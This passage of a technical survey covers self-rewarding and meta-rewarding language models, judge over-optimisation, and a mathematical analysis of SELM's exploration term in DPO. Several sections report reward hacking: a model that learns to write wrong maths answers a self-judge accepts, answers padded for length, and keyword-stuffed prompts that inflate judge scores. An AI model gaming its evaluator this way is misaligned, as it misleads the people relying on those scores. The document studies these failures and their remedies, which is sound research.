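The win rate doubled, but the answers became more than twice as long, and these win rates are not length-controlled. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, human raters also preferred later models over a supervised baseline by larger margins. But the raters were the researchers, and the sample was small.

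The model became a slightly better judge even though the later rounds included no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because judging is a form of instruction following. But the judging examples in the seed data had a much larger effect, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Those examples had passed a filter based on human rankings, so people had supplied much of the judge's skill before self-rewarding began.

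### What a self-judge can and cannot add

After the seed data, the model receives no human feedback on preferences in this loop. Its verdicts depend on its parameters, the written scoring instructions and random sampling. If the model predicts users' preferences incorrectly, its own verdicts provide no evidence of the error.

A simplified case shows where this can lead. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy $\pi_t$, which also serves as the reference policy. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

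$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the earlier Shrek example, the policy gave "Ogre." a probability of 60%, the plain "Yes" 35% and the reply in character 5%. After one round, these become about 74%, 25% and 0.5%. The reply in character had the highest hidden reward, but the model makes it rarer because it was already rare.

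Supporters of self-judging can reply that a written judgment differs from a log-probability. Judging may be easier than writing, just as a reader can notice that a poem fails to rhyme without being able to write a better one. If the model correctly picks the reply in character as the best of the three, training on its judgments will make that reply more common. This training adds no new information about people, but it helps the model use the information it already has. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this account. The win rate improved in most categories of instruction but not in mathematics or logical reasoning, and they concluded that the training mainly helps the model use existing knowledge.

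The reply depends on the model's judgments being better than its ordinary choices, but those judgments are not always consistent. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that different ways of getting a preference from the same model often disagree, and trains the model to make them agree. Treating all of the model's own labels as certain can also make it overconfident in its mistakes. *CREAM* (2024) addresses this by learning less from pairs that different reward models rank differently.

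Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judging on school mathematics problems, where a hidden answer key could show whether the judge was right. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated answers, judged them without seeing the key, and trained with DPO on accepted answers against rejected ones. The share of answers that the judge accepts is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers accepted and $f$ the share of wrong answers accepted. Before training, the model was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, for an overall pass rate of 71.6%. After two rounds, the pass rate averaged 93.8% over three runs, but accuracy was still only 20.2%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

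Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Even when Zhou required three judges from different families to agree, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's pass rate was not inflated, so the false acceptances came from optimising against the judge.

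Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning, accuracy started at 83.6%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 8.6 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model does badly.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer had not helped. Requiring a committed answer is hard to apply to instruction following, because a request for a travel blog has no single answer that the judge can work out and compare with the candidate's.

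### Over-optimising a judge

The same problem can arise with any fixed judge. An answer's score reflects its real quality plus some error, so training that favours high scores favours errors that raise the score as well as real quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average.

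In this simple case, choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality, but quality rises more slowly than the scores. Quality starts to fall when the policy finds answers that score highly mainly because of the judge's errors, often on answers unlike anything in the judge's training data. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It occurred in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Collecting new responses from the model does not solve the problem if the same judge makes the same errors about them.

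If a judge slightly prefers longer answers, for example, the highest-scoring answer in each group will tend to be long and the lowest-scoring one short. DPO then trains the model to write more, and the next round starts from longer answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a successor to self-rewarding, counters this when choosing pairs. It treats answers with scores near the top as equally good and those with scores near the bottom as equally bad, then picks the shortest of the good answers as the winner and the longest of the bad ones as the loser. A number $\rho$ sets how wide these groups are. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least 4.2, and the loser is the longest scoring at most 3.8.

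With this control off, answers in the fourth round of self-rewarding training averaged 2,063 characters, with a raw win rate of 36.1% and a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%. With $\rho = 0.3$, the average fell to 1,806 characters and the raw win rate to 32.0%, but the length-controlled rate rose to 35.8%. This suggests that the extra four points of raw win rate came from length. A cruder rule that removed answers over 2,500 characters lowered both win rates compared with the third round.

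Other biases work the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case in which an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt to improve its scores from a judge. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser wrapped every explanation in stock text full of them. The scores rose although the new text added no meaning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes one way to correct such a bias, which is to retrain the preference model on extra pairs in which the flattering, padded or vague version loses.

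### Why self-improvement stalls

Self-rewarding trains the model to write answers but only indirectly improves its judging. If the answers improve faster than the judge, its scores stop separating good answers from better ones. Meta-rewarding addresses this by adding a third task, in which the model judges its own judgments.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 5,000 prompts in each of four rounds. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times, giving about 385,000 written judgments per round. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose scores varied most, because that variation indicated uncertainty in the model's judgments. The model then compared pairs of judgments of that answer and chose the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgments became a preference pair for training the model as a judge, alongside the usual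 pairs of answers.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding scored 29.1% and self-rewarding 27.3%, but each score has a margin of error of about two points.

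It is less clear whether better judging caused the difference. In one test, each model ranked a set of answers, and GPT-4 then compared the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarded model's order 64.5% of the time and with the self-rewarded model's 64.4%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled in advance, the meta-rewarded model scored 57.4%, the self-rewarded model 53.0%, and the original model 56.0%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

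Training also biased the judge towards generous scores. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the more generous one 63% of the time initially and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to recognise further improvement. The researchers therefore trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

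Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a different reason for stalling, which is that the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. When they ran self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When the two answers are almost the same, these changes nearly cancel, so the model learns little from the pair even if the label is correct.

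In each round of their remedy, the current model and the original fine-tuned model both answer every prompt, and the lowest-scoring answer from either becomes the loser. The researchers first train a temporary model on these pairs. If it writes an answer that scores higher than the current winner, that answer replaces the winner. They then train the current model on the improved pairs.

Two rounds of this method raised Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used similar compute. Four rounds with the old losing answers but without the temporary model gave 25.7%, so most of the gain came from keeping weak answers in the comparison. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.5% to 34.0%, but Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 35.6% to 38.7%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama hardly improved at all.

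In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the off-the-shelf judge AutoJ-6B gave results similar to self-judging, and the larger AutoJ-13B gave better ones. But a larger outside judge does not always improve on self-judging. In the meta-rewarding experiments, the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling-RM led to a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% from self-judging, perhaps because Starling favours long answers. Another method, SPPO, reached 38.8% from the same starting model with labels from the much smaller PairRM, almost matching meta-rewarding's final result.

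*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the judge's lack of new information more directly. It uses a challenger that writes difficult tasks, a solver that answers them and a separate reward model as judge. The judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. In some pairs, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt.

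Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. The solver's answer won 87.9% of comparisons in the first round and about 66% later, when the tasks were harder. The assembled answers won only 21.1% at first, so most of those labels were wrong. They won more than half from the fourth round on, and eventually about 70% to 80%.

With Qwen3-4B-Base as both challenger and solver, the system improved through all ten rounds, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. When the researchers froze the judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds. The final score, averaged over three open-ended benchmarks, was 16.4 with the frozen judge and 20.8 with the trained one. Chu and colleagues describe the method as using "zero data", but the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data, so the system had information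 about what people like before the first round.

A more accurate judge may not produce a better policy. *S3Gym* (2026) measured how well seven models judged their own play in games, across 116,117 moves. Models that judged individual moves more accurately did not improve more afterwards; the correlation was weak and slightly negative. This evidence comes from games, which differ from writing tasks.

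### Simulated raters and real people

People rarely answer the queries during active training, though they sometimes compare the finished models, as in the studies by Guo and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. *ActiveDPO* (2025) trained a reward model on human judgments and used it to label new responses, to avoid paying annotators in every iteration. It also used the reward model to evaluate the policy, so if the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors, the evaluation will count the result as an improvement.

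*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also uses a deterministic reward model as the oracle, following earlier work. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matches offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, but the labels come from a simulator built on Google's Gemini. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses existing preference datasets and synthetic data. Stored human labels are real judgments, but they limit an active method to pairs that somebody has already compared.

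A deterministic oracle always picks the answer it scores higher, however small the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater facing a score difference of 0.2 picks the better answer only 55% of the time, and it would take about 270 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. This matters especially for active methods, which often look for pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. A human verdict would help if the reward model has too little data to predict the outcome, but would be nearly random if the two answers are close in quality. A deterministic oracle gives a clear answer in both cases, so it can make active selection look more useful than it would be with people.

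Singhal and colleagues include a filter that removes pairs for which their reward models predict a preference close to 50/50. The filter made only a small difference in their experiments, but their oracle had no random noise for it to avoid. They acknowledge this limitation and leave tests with noisy or human feedback for future work.

Adding random noise would solve only part of the problem. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulate ties and surprising results, but each of their 100 items has one true value that every rater tries to estimate. Real people may want different things, and then asking more of them reveals the disagreement without settling it. Simulated raters also answer immediately, whereas a fully online method with human raters would have to wait for their answers after every update.

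*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) did use people's live choices to adapt a model's answers, in a small study with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers and chose the answer they preferred. The method used the first 15 choices to estimate that person's tastes, starting from features already learned from synthetic data. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer came from GPT-4o without personalisation and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), so fifteen choices were enough to be useful when the method already had suitable features. The study measured the benefit of adapting to the user, but not how much careful selection of the questions would add.

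## Self-Exploring Language Models: an optimism term in the training loss

Online DPO finds untested answers only by chance. Zhang and colleagues add a term to its loss that is meant to make the model more likely to write such answers. Their method, Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), needs neither a separate reward model nor an estimate of uncertainty. They first released it in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

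### Optimism about untested answers

SELM applies an old principle from reinforcement learning called optimism in the face of uncertainty. A learner that follows it assumes an untested option is as good as the evidence allows, and tries it. The learner then either finds a useful option or corrects its estimate. Without this optimism, a learner can keep choosing a mediocre option indefinitely because it never collects the evidence that would raise its estimates of the others.

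Most optimistic methods begin by measuring how uncertain each estimate is. This is hard for language models because exact confidence bounds are often impossible to compute, and the usual substitute, training several reward models and seeing where they disagree, multiplies the computation required. Zhang and colleagues build optimism into the fitting of the reward instead of measuring uncertainty.

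In the earlier Shrek example, the stored comparisons covered "Ogre." and the plain "Yes, I can do that", but not the reply in character. Suppose that two reward models both put the plain "Yes" one point ahead of "Ogre.", while one gives the reply in character a high score and the other a low one. Both fit the comparisons equally well. Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of the reward model whose best response scores highest. In its simplest form, their objective for a prompt $x$ is

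$$\max_r \Big[ -\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}) + \alpha \max_y r(x,y) \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D})$ is the usual loss of a reward model on the comparisons $\mathcal{D}$. The optimism coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy on those comparisons the method will give up for a higher best score. The objective has two levels: the inner maximisation finds the best response under a given reward, and the outer one chooses the reward. A policy trained on the chosen reward will tend to write the reply in character, and the oracle can then judge whether it deserved its high score.

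Taken literally, this objective has no solution. Adding 100 to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raises the optimism term by $100\alpha$, so the scores could grow without limit while the ranking of responses stayed the same.

### From two levels to one loss

Zhang and colleagues replace the best response with the best policy, which comes to the same thing, since the best policy would put all its probability on the best response. They then make two changes. They subtract the average reward of the reference policy's responses, so that the term measures how much better than the reference a policy could be, and they add the familiar penalty for leaving the reference. The objective becomes

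$$\max_r \Big[ -\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}) + \alpha \max_\pi F(\pi; r) \Big],$$

$$F(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y')] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The subtraction also removes the problem with constants, because adding 100 to every score now adds 100 to both averages.

The inner problem has an exact solution. The reference policy's average reward does not depend on $\pi$, so the best $\pi$ is the same as in ordinary RLHF. Substituting this policy into $F$ gives

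$$\max_\pi F(\pi;r) = \beta \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y')], \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The sum $Z(x)$ disappears when the reward takes the form of DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Then $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ equals $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, each term of the sum reduces to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the probabilities add up to one. Since $\log 1 = 0$, only the subtracted average remains:

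$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(x,y)] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training cannot change the part with $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it drops out. With the same substitution, the reward model's loss becomes the DPO loss, and the two-level problem turns into a single loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SELM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

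The new term lowers the log-probability of responses that the reference policy writes.

The term for the best achievable reward, $\beta \log Z(x)$, has dropped out of the formula, and the whole bonus now comes from the subtraction. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that without the subtraction, the bonus would be a constant and training would be ordinary DPO, though they accept SELM's final term as a valid bonus.

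The term can also be read as a reward for moving the policy away from the reference, since the average $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This does not simply undo RLHF's penalty, because that penalty averages over the trained policy's responses, while SELM's term averages over the reference's. SELM's term is large when the policy assigns low probability to responses that the reference often gives.

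In the Shrek example, the DPO loss on the stored comparisons is the same for a policy that gives the reply in character 90% of the time and one that gives it 1% of the time. SELM's loss is lower for the first policy because its divergence is 2.11, compared with 0.16 for the second. Training with SELM therefore favours the policy that would submit the untested reply to the oracle.

However, the term also grows if the policy nearly eliminates the reply in character. The gap between the best policy's reward and the reference's average can widen in two ways, by raising the best response or by lowering something that the reference writes, and training could do either to the reply in character. Lowering is much less effective, since the reply's probability would have to fall to about $10^{-19}$ before the divergence reached 2.11. But gradient training moves in small steps from its starting point,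 and the direction of the early steps determines whether the reply becomes more or less likely.

### Which responses gain probability

A calculation with three responses illustrates the early steps. It follows from Zhang and colleagues' loss but is not in their paper. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After some DPO updates, the current policy gives them 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The policy computes these probabilities from one adjustable number per response, the logit $z_i$, using the softmax formula $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

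Lowering the reference policy's responses pushes each logit down in proportion to how often the reference writes that response. But the probabilities must still sum to one, so whatever one response loses returns to all of them in proportion to their current probabilities. In units of $\alpha\beta$, the net push on each logit is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] = \pi_\theta(i) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(i).$$

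| Response | Reference | Current policy | Push down | Returned | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.50 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

If we add these pushes to the logits once, the probabilities become 0.434, 0.406 and 0.160. C's probability rises further, and A's falls further.

When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so every net push is zero and the term has no effect. A real language model does not have a separate logit for each response, but this result still holds because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples. DPO has to change the policy first, and the optimism term then amplifies that change. If DPO had moved the policy to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 instead, the net pushes would be +0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the term would make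 the rare response even rarer. The term therefore favours responses whose probability has risen since the reference was fixed, whether or not they are rare.

Zhang and colleagues write the same gradient as an average over the current policy's responses, each pushed down with weight $e^{-\hat r/\beta}$. In the example, the weights are 1.11 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C, so responses with low implicit rewards are pushed down hardest. They conclude that the term guides the policy towards more rewarding responses. They also note that in DPO, the distance from the reference affects only the size of each pair's update, while the new term changes the direction of training.

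How far this counts as guidance depends on why C's implicit reward is high. C may have beaten A in a comparison, in which case the term reinforces the oracle's preference. Or C may never have been compared, and gained only because A lost and some of A's probability moved to C. The term amplifies both kinds of gain equally. Amplifying an accidental gain can still be useful because it makes the model more likely to write C, but the mistake stays in the model unless a later verdict corrects it.

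This bears on Zhang and colleagues' argument that SELM is more selective than DPO. DPO tends to lower the probability of the reference policy's own responses, and the average implicit reward of those responses is negative whenever the trained policy differs from the reference (−0.012$\beta$ in the three-response example). Zhang and colleagues describe this as an indiscriminate preference for unseen responses.

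Their support for this is a theorem. Take any policy $\pi_\rho$ and compute its implicit rewards, then find the policy that makes the average implicit reward as low as possible, with a KL penalty for leaving $\pi_\rho$. According to the theorem, SELM's term lowers the probability of exactly the responses that this low-reward policy would write. The proof takes one line:

$$\pi_\rho\, e^{-\hat r_\rho/\beta} = \pi_\rho \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\rho} = \pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

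The low-reward policy is the reference policy, regardless of what $\pi_\rho$ was. The theorem is correct, but it follows from the definition of the implicit reward, which measures every response against the reference. It does not show which unseen responses an oracle would like. SELM also increases the same divergence that grows under DPO, so any selectivity must come from the comparisons, including those collected in later rounds.

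### Three rounds of training

The practical algorithm uses UltraFeedback's prompts and stored answers, about 61,000 preference pairs, split into three equal portions. Each portion serves for one round:

1. The current reference policy writes one new answer to every prompt in the portion.
2. PairRM ranks the new answer together with the two stored ones. The best of the three becomes the winner and the worst becomes the loser.
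3. The model trains on these pairs with the SELM loss.
4. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next round.

SELM influences which answers the model generates but does not select which ones to label, because PairRM ranks every new answer. Iterative DPO with the same steps therefore uses the same number of labels. SELM can save labels only if its answers are informative enough for the model to reach a given quality with fewer labels.

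The order of the steps also limits what optimism can do. In the first round, the new answers come from a model that has not yet trained with the optimism term. In the last, the term shapes the final model, but the oracle does not judge that model's answers. Optimism can therefore influence only the answers collected in the second and third rounds. Those rounds also use new prompts, so if training makes an untested answer to an earlier prompt more likely, the oracle never judges that answer. Only a general tendency carries over, such as speaking in character more often, which the oracle can judge on other prompts.

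Because the reference policy is replaced each round, the optimism term also keeps no record of what earlier models wrote. It measures departures only from the latest reference, so an answer that was common two rounds ago but is now rare looks the same as one that no model has tried. In practice, each round trains on a fresh portion of data of the same size with the same $\alpha$, so nothing in the procedure shifts the balance from optimism toward the comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen as feedback accumulates. They also prove a bound on the total regret for a theoretical version that keeps all its comparisons and forms pairs differently.

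With the published settings, the optimism term appears weak relative to DPO at the start of a round. The Hugging Face model cards for the final models, *SELM-Zephyr-7B-iter-3* and *SELM-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-iter-3*, list $\beta = 0.01$ for both, with $\alpha = 0.001$ for Zephyr and $0.0001$ for Llama. At the start of a round, DPO raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(0) = 0.005$. The paper's algorithm listing multiplies the optimism term by $\alpha$, not $\alpha\beta$, and estimates the average from the one new answer per prompt. If training followed this listing, the term lowers the new answer's log-probability with a weight of 0.001 for Zephyr, a fifth of DPO's weight, and 0.0001 for Llama, a fiftieth of DPO's weight.

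The two parts of the loss can push the probability of the same answer in opposite directions. If Zephyr's new answer wins the ranking, DPO raises its probability with a weight of 0.005 and optimism lowers it with a weight of 0.001, for a net increase of 0.004 in weight. If the answer loses, both terms lower its probability, with a combined weight of 0.006. If it comes in the middle, only optimism affects it directly. At the start of a round, the optimism term's effects cancel on average across possible samples, as in the three-response example, so they mostly add noise.

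Each round is a single pass over the data, in batches of 256 pairs for Zephyr and 128 for Llama, so a third of the dataset provides about 80 updates for Zephyr and 160 for Llama. Zhang and colleagues found that using too many rounds with the same total amount of data made iterative DPO unstable.

### How much of the gain comes from optimism

Zhang and colleagues tested SELM on two models. The supervised checkpoint of Zephyr-7B first went through a round of standard DPO on the first portion of the data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, went straight into SELM. In the abstract and introduction, they emphasise gains of 16.24 and 11.75 points over these respective starting models in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

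Iterative DPO achieves most of that improvement without SELM's optimism term. The researchers ran it as a baseline with the same rounds, new answers and PairRM rankings. They tuned it by searching over the number of rounds, the batch size, the learning rate and the rule for updating pairs, then reused the best settings for SELM. The length-controlled win rates were as follows.

| Stage | Zephyr, iterative DPO | Zephyr, SELM | Llama, iterative DPO | Llama, SELM |
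|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.01 | 8.01 | 22.92 | 22.92 |
| After initial DPO | 15.41 | 15.41 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 20.53 | 20.52 | 30.89 | 31.09 |
| Round 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 33.91 | 33.53 |
| Round 3 | 22.19 | 24.25 | 33.17 | 34.67 |

Of Zephyr's 16.24-point gain, 7.40 points came from the initial DPO, 6.78 from three rounds of iterative DPO and 2.06 from optimism. Llama gained 10.25 points from iteration and 1.50 from optimism. Optimism contributed about 13% of the total gain for both models. Its share of Llama's gain is smaller if each method is scored by its best round, because iterative DPO peaked at 33.91 in the second round, 0.76 below SELM's best score.

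SELM's advantage also appears late. The two methods are level after the first round, as expected if optimism works mainly by improving the next round's answers. But iterative DPO is slightly ahead on both models after the second round, when SELM has trained on answers from an optimistic model. All the evidence for the optimism term on this benchmark therefore comes from the third round. This pattern could reflect a benefit that takes two rounds to build up, or random variation.

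The scores are averages over three runs, but the paper's table gives no error estimates. The model cards on Hugging Face report a separate set of results, which provides a rough check. They list a length-controlled win rate of 24.31 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training, against 22.92 in the paper. That 1.39-point difference for the same model is nearly as large as the 1.50 points that optimism adds. The cards list 32.02, 35.65 and 33.47 for the three SELM rounds, so the third round is worse than the second, whereas the paper reports steady improvement.

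Zephyr's results match the paper more closely. Hugging Face lists 14.45 after the initial DPO and then 20.28, 23.40 and 24.00. The largest difference from the paper is about 1.6 points, in the second round. Neither card includes iterative DPO, so they give no second estimate of what optimism adds, but they do show that scores can shift by one or two points without any change of method. In a later re-test by Li and colleagues, SELM's win rate was about one point above DPO's on one model and about one point below it on another.

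Other measurements from the third round lean towards SELM by small margins.

| Measure | Zephyr, iterative DPO | Zephyr, SELM | Llama, iterative DPO | Llama, SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 19.88 | 21.05 | 32.18 | 34.78 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,717 | 1,694 | 1,930 | 1,948 |
| MT-Bench | 7.46 | 7.61 | 8.18 | 8.25 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.85 | 7.74 | 8.60 | 8.53 |
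| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.06 | 7.49 | 7.77 | 7.98 |
| Average of six academic benchmarks | 58.4 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 |

Longer answers do not explain SELM's lead, since the lengths are almost the same. On MT-Bench, the lead comes entirely from the second turn of each conversation, and SELM scores slightly lower on first turns with both models. This is odd because SELM trains only on single-turn prompts. The pattern may be due to chance, since there are only 80 follow-up questions, or optimism may make the model more flexible when a user asks it to revise an answer.

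The academic benchmarks cover school mathematics, common sense, science questions, resistance to popular misconceptions and emotional understanding. Here too, preference training as a whole matters far more than optimism. Zephyr's average rose from 50.3 to 57.0 with the initial DPO, and further rounds of either method added at most 2.3 points. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 47.2% after the initial DPO to 43.2% with iterative DPO and 43.8% with SELM, so optimism barely reduced the loss. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax.

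Zhang and colleagues also compared the models directly with each other on the AlpacaEval instructions, rather than with GPT-4 Turbo. SELM beat iterative DPO when both used the same amount of data and the same number of rounds. With Zephyr, SELM won even when iterative DPO had trained on twice as much data. This is their most direct evidence that optimism reduces the number of labels needed, although iterative DPO had nearly stopped improving by its third round, so the extra data may not have helped it much.

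Comparisons with other published models are weaker evidence about the optimism term. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with SELM scored 34.67 on AlpacaEval 2.0, just above Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 33.17. But iterative DPO without optimism also matched or passed the 70B model on AlpacaEval, and the 70B model led the SELM-trained Llama on MT-Bench, 9.01 to 8.25. The paper's accompanying repository, *Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM)* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), also includes a script for training Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, but the paper's results tables cover only the Zephyr and Llama versions.

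### Setting the amount of optimism

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the balance between trying new answers and using what the model has already learned from the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.005, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001 and chose the one with the highest average score from an external reward model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. With Zephyr, SELM behaved much like iterative DPO at 0.0001. A large value made it over-optimistic and less effective, as expected, since the optimism term can grow without limit.

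They selected 0.001 for Zephyr but 0.0001 for Llama, a setting that on Zephyr was hardly distinguishable from having no optimism term. Llama may be more sensitive to the term. If it is not, the 1.50-point difference in the third round is more likely noise than an effect of exploration.

To see how $\alpha$ changed Zephyr's answers, Zhang and colleagues had the model respond to about 2,000 held-out prompts and scored the responses with PairRM. After the second round, higher values of $\alpha$ produced more high-scoring responses. With $\alpha$ fixed, scores also rose from one round to the next, which they interpret as a shift from exploring to exploiting. But PairRM had also supplied the training labels, so these scores do not independently confirm that the answers were better. The model also chose the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so the test does not show how varied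 its responses would be during data collection.

In the first of two further tests using the implicit reward, SELM-trained Zephyr assigned higher implicit rewards after one round than DPO-trained Zephyr did to the stored answers in UltraFeedback's test set. This can happen even though the optimism term lowers log-probabilities, because other models wrote the stored answers, and probability taken from the reference policy's own responses can shift to them. Rewards were higher for both chosen and rejected answers, so at this stage the term was raising the probability of unfamiliar answers in general, regardless of quality.

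In the second test, each model wrote three responses per prompt after two rounds, and SELM's had higher implicit rewards than DPO's on most prompts. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of active exploration towards high-reward responses, but there is a simpler explanation. If each model's samples are scored with its own implicit reward, the average is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far the model has moved from its reference. A higher average would then mean that SELM moved further than DPO did, which its loss encourages. It would not show whether an oracle would prefer the new responses.

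## Other exploration bonuses and whether they make the model explore

SELM is one of several methods that add an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. Two similar methods, XPO and VPO, came out in the same month, May 2024, and use nearly the same term. Two later methods, COPO and DEPO, estimate how thoroughly past data cover each response and reward the model for trying responses that the data cover poorly. However, Li and colleagues have proved that a common theoretical form of the bonus produces no exploration.

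### One term, three choices of distribution

SELM, XPO and VPO all lower the log-probability of responses drawn from some comparison distribution $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + c\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad c>0.$$

As these responses lose probability, other responses gain it, including some that are untested. The methods differ mainly in $\mu$. SELM sets $\mu$ to the latest reference policy, which it replaces after every round.

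*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference fixed at the original model. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the original model, and the bonus covers all of the original model's responses collected so far. The bonus therefore pushes down the probability of the original model's common answers in every round, whereas SELM stops doing so once its newest reference no longer gives them. The bonus still does not cover answers that became common only during training. XPO's guarantees also apply to a version that draws the second response from a mixture of all earlier policies, which would include those answers.

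Xie and colleagues justify the term by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy. For every response $y$,

$$V^*(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

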